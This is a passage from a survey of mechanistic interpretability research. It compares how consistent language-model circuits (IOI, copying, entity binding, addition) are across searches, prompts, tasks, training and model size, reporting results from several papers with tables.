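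A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The edges that appeared in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only the 410M model showed a statistically reliable advantage on the band used for the search, and that advantage was just 1.9 percentage points.

### One mechanism or several?

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that many subgraphs describe one mechanism, while Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist. The two papers, which share an author (Jingcheng Niu), conflict less in their findings than in their conclusions. In both, the circuits vary from one search to the next, but the edges that recur account for most of the behaviour.

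Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same mechanism. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that researchers must fix the level of description before they compare circuits. If they can choose any level afterwards, any two models with the same outputs count as having the same interpretation. The copying circuits differ when described as lists of edges, but they may all find the earlier occurrence of a word and copy what came next.

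Once researchers have fixed the level, they can use experiments to tell the explanations apart. To look for a spare part, they could remove the edges that A does not share with B and measure whether B's contribution rises from near zero. To distinguish parallel circuits from one mechanism, they could keep the shared edges and combine half of A's other edges with half of B's. Most mixtures should break both circuits if A and B are separate chains, but many should work if A and B are selections from one calculation.

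The core found in most copying circuits is roughly such a mixture, and it works almost perfectly. For copying, this favours a single mechanism that the circuits outline in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues are more cautious about parallel pathways, saying that their results are consistent with them but that only targeted ablation of multiple circuits could provide specific evidence.

For IOI, the evidence that the intact model uses both low-overlap circuits is much weaker. Researchers could compare the signals inside the two circuits, A and B. For example, they could take the signal in A that encodes which name is repeated and insert it into B. If B then predicts a name other than the one A's signal marks as repeated, the circuits share at least that step, even if they have few edges in common.

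## Generality across prompts, tasks and models

A circuit found on one set of prompts may not describe the model elsewhere, even if the model uses a single mechanism on those prompts. Tests on new prompts, other tasks and other models suggest that attention heads often keep their roles, while the lists of edges and neurons in the circuit change much more.

### Worst cases among ordinary prompts

*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) ran three published circuits on every pairing of 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts to find the prompts on which the circuits fail worst. The table shows the KL divergence between each circuit's output and the full model's over these million pairs.

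| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

For comparison, the divergence was only 0.43 in the earlier example where the probability of "Mary" fell from 70% to 28%.

The prompts on which the IOI circuit did worst often mentioned a kiss or a necklace, perhaps because parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts. Seven of the documentation circuit's ten worst cases had the same corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter named "file". In these cases the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. The greater-than circuit did better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

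This test was harder than the ones the circuits had already passed. In the original IOI data, a clean prompt and its corrupted version differed only in their names. In this test they could also differ in the object and the place, so the ablated parts of the model could carry information about the wrong object. Because the test used KL divergence, the results are good evidence that the circuits don't reproduce the model's whole output, but weaker evidence that the IOI circuit picks the wrong name.

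The paper also calculates how many prompts a worst-case test needs. With 1,282 random prompts, there is a 95% chance that the 96th percentile of error in the sample is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. That gives an upper limit on the error for 95% of prompts, but only for prompts from the same source.

### Prompts that repeat both names

Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-2 small makes more mistakes when an IOI prompt repeats both names. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the circuit itself on such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). One version adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, and another also adds "Mary sat on a bench". If the circuit just discarded repeated names, it should fail on both. The table shows the logit difference in favour of "Mary".

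| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Original circuit | Extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does far better than the full model on the new prompts because of how researchers test it. The circuit specifies token positions, and its only path into the heads that detect duplicates starts at the second "John". The test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values, so these heads can detect that John's name repeats but not that Mary's does. This ablation therefore leads the circuit to the right answer. In the full model, some of the same heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

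Nainani and colleagues then traced a new circuit for each kind of prompt and needed no new heads. Adding ten edges from the second "Mary", and another ten from the third, brought the circuit's logit difference to 77% and 79% of the model's. They describe this as strong generalisation, which is fair for the heads. But the published circuit, which includes token positions, does not generalise. Tests on the original prompts could not have shown this, because those prompts repeat only one name.

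It is still unclear how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2, which marks each word with the word before it, favours whichever name appeared first.

### One task, several families of prompts

To see how circuits differ between prompts, researchers need a way to trace them one prompt at a time. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do this by asking why each head attends where it does. Their method, ACC++, works as follows:

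1. Choose a head that attends from one token to another.
2. Split the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Split each output further, into the directions that the head uses when it compares its query with its key. Each piece is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals with integrated gradients and remove them one by one until the head's attention to that token falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges in the circuit.
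5. Repeat the process for the heads that sent those signals.

The method needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. It covers part of what attribution graphs with fixed attention leave out, although it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal.

Franco and colleagues traced IOI circuits for prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups that followed the wording. So the prompt changes that affect the circuit can differ between models, even when both are small and do the same task.

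Many of GPT-2's heads received similar signals in both groups, but name mover 9.9 received very different ones. When the right name came second in the opening clause, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that an automated labelling system described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right name came first, that signal would have marked the wrong name, and head 9.9 relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Describing head 9.9 as copying the right name is therefore correct for both groups but leaves out the difference in how it finds the name. The labels are less certain than the grouping, because a language model wrote and judged them, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small passed a test of whether the label fit better than chance.

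Translation gave a similar result. In mGPT, a multilingual model, circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. The distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.83 with the syntactic distance between the languages, though four languages give only six pairs.

### When one dataset contains several mechanisms

Most searches average edge scores over a whole dataset and return one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this approach on a dataset that involves more than one mechanism. They mixed addition problems with an entity-binding task, in which the prompt lists the object in each box and the model must name the object in one box. The table shows the faithfulness of EAP-IG circuits containing 5% of the edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

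| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks barely work on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit works well on both tasks. Nearly all of its edges (98%) are also in at least one of the single-task circuits. It is therefore two circuits joined together, and its faithfulness score does not show this.

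The same thing could happen within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the kind of names. For 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit was about as faithful on the other variant as that variant's own circuit.

| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
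| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. In Qwen2.5-7B, an entity-binding circuit for questions about the first item in a list of eight had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the last item.

A circuit can transfer from one task to another but not back because the first task requires everything the second does and more. This may be why, in Llama, the circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but the circuit for two did not work for three. Failure in both directions is stronger evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms, though the circuits might still share the step that produces the answer and differ only in the parts that read each sentence structure.

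Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching for circuits. They score every edge on each prompt separately, group prompts with similar important edges, and run an ordinary search on each group. The grouping always separated prompts from different tasks. For the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the new circuits divided clearly by variant in four cases, compared with two for a random split. For the other pairs, sorting was not consistently better than a random split, even though the researchers specified the number of variants in advance. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems right given these results.

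### A separate circuit for every prompt

*Query Circuits* looks for a circuit that explains a single answer. This is useful for questions that don't belong to a well-defined task, but it makes circuits harder to find and score.

The usual faithfulness score divides by the gap between the model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, which can be tiny for a single question. On one multiple-choice question, the usual score was 2.15, although the circuit's performance missed the model's by more than the whole gap. *Query Circuits* replaces this score with one that treats errors in both directions alike and cannot fall below 0:

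score = 1 − min(|model − circuit| / |model − model on corrupted prompt|, 1)

Here "circuit" is the circuit's performance on the clean prompt. The question above scores 0 on this measure.

EAP-IG works less well on one prompt than on many, because averaging removes some of the noise in the gradients. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on average, while a circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. The proposed remedy is to write nine paraphrases of a question, find a circuit for each version, and keep whichever of the ten circuits scores best on the original. For questions from the MMLU benchmark in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, these circuits reached an average score of 0.6 with 1.3% of the edges. EAP-IG needed 52% of the edges to reach that score using only the original question.

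Some of this gain may come from choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question used to score them, so the fair baseline is the best of ten random circuits rather than a single one. Some evidence suggests that the best circuits' scores are not only due to luck. For one IOI prompt, 66 edges appeared in the circuits from every paraphrase and in the circuit for the whole dataset, although each circuit had only 500 edges. In a separate test on 32 prompts with gender stereotypes, removing gender-related features found in the best circuit lowered GPT-2 small's bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the worst circuit.

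### Do stable circuits predict good performance?

If a model uses a different circuit for each kind of prompt, it may also fail on kinds it has rarely seen. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* tests this idea on addition in Gemma-2-2B. It sorts the problems into 64 types by how many digits, from one to eight, each of the two numbers has. The paper scores every edge for each type, then compares types by the correlation between their edge rankings.

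At a correlation cutoff of 0.6, the types formed about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in different groups from those with a longer second number, although a model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could treat them alike. Accuracy also differed between them, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types formed one group, so they still share important edges. The paper reports similar links for Boolean expressions and sports questions, and finds that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

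For addition, the link is a correlation in a single model, and it doesn't hold for every task. GPT-2 small's IOI circuits differ with the order of the names, but in Rai and colleagues' tests the model answered 98.8% of prompts correctly with one order and 99.6% with the other.

### Is a circuit specific to its task?

A circuit that recurs on every prompt might still reveal little about the task, because the model may need the same parts for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and ARC's easy and hard science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

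For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top 10% of parts by attribution score. A task's circuit then consisted of the parts that appeared for at least half of its prompts. They did this once with whole components (heads and MLP blocks) and once with individual neurons, and measured three things:

- **Reuse** is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
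- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy lost by removing the task's circuit instead of a random set of similar parts, as a share of the model's normal accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit, minus the average loss from removing the other tasks' circuits.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
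| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits are consistent but hardly task-specific. Removing the addition circuit damages other tasks about as much as removing their own circuits does. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but few of their neurons recur from one prompt to the next.

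Part of the component result follows from ranking whole MLP blocks against single heads. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, and the top 10% is 24 components. On addition problems, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so high reuse and low specificity were almost inevitable in this model. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the specificity gaps with EAP-IG were also small (−0.6 to 2.7 points) in the Llama and Qwen models, where the circuits for two tasks shared only 45% to 49% of their combined components.

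Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. The effect was clearly task-specific only for addition, where the removal eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks. For every other task, removing the exclusive components reduced accuracy on other tasks at least as much as on the task itself.

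The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the prompts' content. Li and Subramani repeated the test in Gemma-2-2B with sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. Removing the 256 features common to most IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. If so, a circuit made of shared features would miss those that select the name.

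The circuits varied more with the search method than with the task. EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. The overlap between methods was still above chance, since two random sets that each contain 10% of the components would score about 0.05. RelP took its gradient on the corrupted prompt, which corresponds to denoising, while EAP-IG averaged over the path between the clean and corrupted prompts. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from the direction of patching rather than the rules for calculating gradients.

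### Reuse as a finding

Circuits for different tasks may share heads because a model with limited capacity reuses them, and not because the search failed. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the GPT-2 medium circuit for IOI with the one for a task that lists coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. The two circuits share 25 of 32 important heads (78%). Their steps also match, with heads that detect a repeated word guiding later heads that copy the answer. This guidance directs the later heads' attention away from certain positions in IOI and towards certain positions in the colour task.

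This is evidence for a shared mechanism, because the heads do recognisably similar work in both tasks. Overlap alone would be much weaker evidence, since Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which have no obvious steps in common. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six of their circuits contained the same 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of those heads gave 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Such components may be necessary for almost any task without explaining how the model does any of them. A researcher who wants to show that two related tasks share a mechanism should therefore also check that an unrelated task doesn't depend on the same components.

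### Training, size and model family

Early circuit analyses of large models were case studies. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues studied how the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla chooses the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A 2024 review by Rai and colleagues cites this work as a demonstration that circuit techniques scale. Lieberum and colleagues did find a small set of heads and MLP blocks that act on the answer. They explained some of these heads as tracking an item's place in a list, but this explanation was only partly right when they replaced the usual letters with random labels.

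In 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B, the largest model they tested, as it evaluated Boolean expressions. Circuits with less than 0.04% of the edges performed about as well as the full model. The circuit for prompts with instructions overlapped substantially with the one for prompts with worked examples.

The most systematic early comparison is by Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, greater-than, gendered pronouns and subject–verb agreement in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training whatever the model's size, at about the time the model learned IOI. Later in training, individual heads sometimes lost their role and others took it over, but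 the circuit's overall procedure stayed the same. Larger models had larger circuits.

This is good evidence that the same types of head recur across model sizes. It is weaker evidence that they must appear at a particular time, because all Pythia models see the same training data in the same order. The heads that suppress repeated names also differ between model families. They work against the right answer in GPT-2 small, but in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name.

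Later work supports the stability of head types but qualifies the rest. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the copying heads were stable in the largest Pythia model they tested, although the edges around them varied more than in smaller models. Franco and colleagues found that circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia respond differently to wording. Li and Subramani followed OLMo-2-1B through training and found that component reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined. That decline is hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was close to chance for most of training.

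| Study | Largest model | Task | Method | What carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues (2023) | Chinchilla 70B | Choosing an answer letter | Patching and direct effects on logits | The search; the explanation only partly |
| Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) | CodeLlama-13B | Boolean expressions | Edge Pruning | Many edges, between two prompt styles |
| Tigges and colleagues (2024) | Pythia-2.8B | Four simple tasks | EAP-IG | Types of head, across sizes and training |
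| Franco and colleagues (2026) | Gemma-2 2B | IOI | ACC++ | Many heads, but not all their signals |
| Li and Subramani (2026) | Qwen3-4B | Six tasks | EAP-IG and RelP | Components, even between unrelated tasks |
| Rai and colleagues (2026) | Llama-3.1-8B | Four tasks | EAP-IG | Circuits, both ways in 43 of 136 pairs |

Systematic comparisons in 2025 and 2026 have mostly used open models of this size. The largest model in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Ahmad and colleagues' study of self-repair has 9 billion. Studies of larger models have examined individual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model of undisclosed size, and Goodfire's demonstration on Qwen3-32B concerned the answer to one riddle.

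Li and Subramani suggest that larger models might have enough capacity to give each task a circuit that is both stable and distinct. There is little sign of this in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Rai and colleagues tested circuits on the same seven pairs of IOI variants in three models. The circuits transferred in both directions for none of the pairs in GPT-2 small, one in Llama-3.1-8B and two in Qwen2.5-7B.
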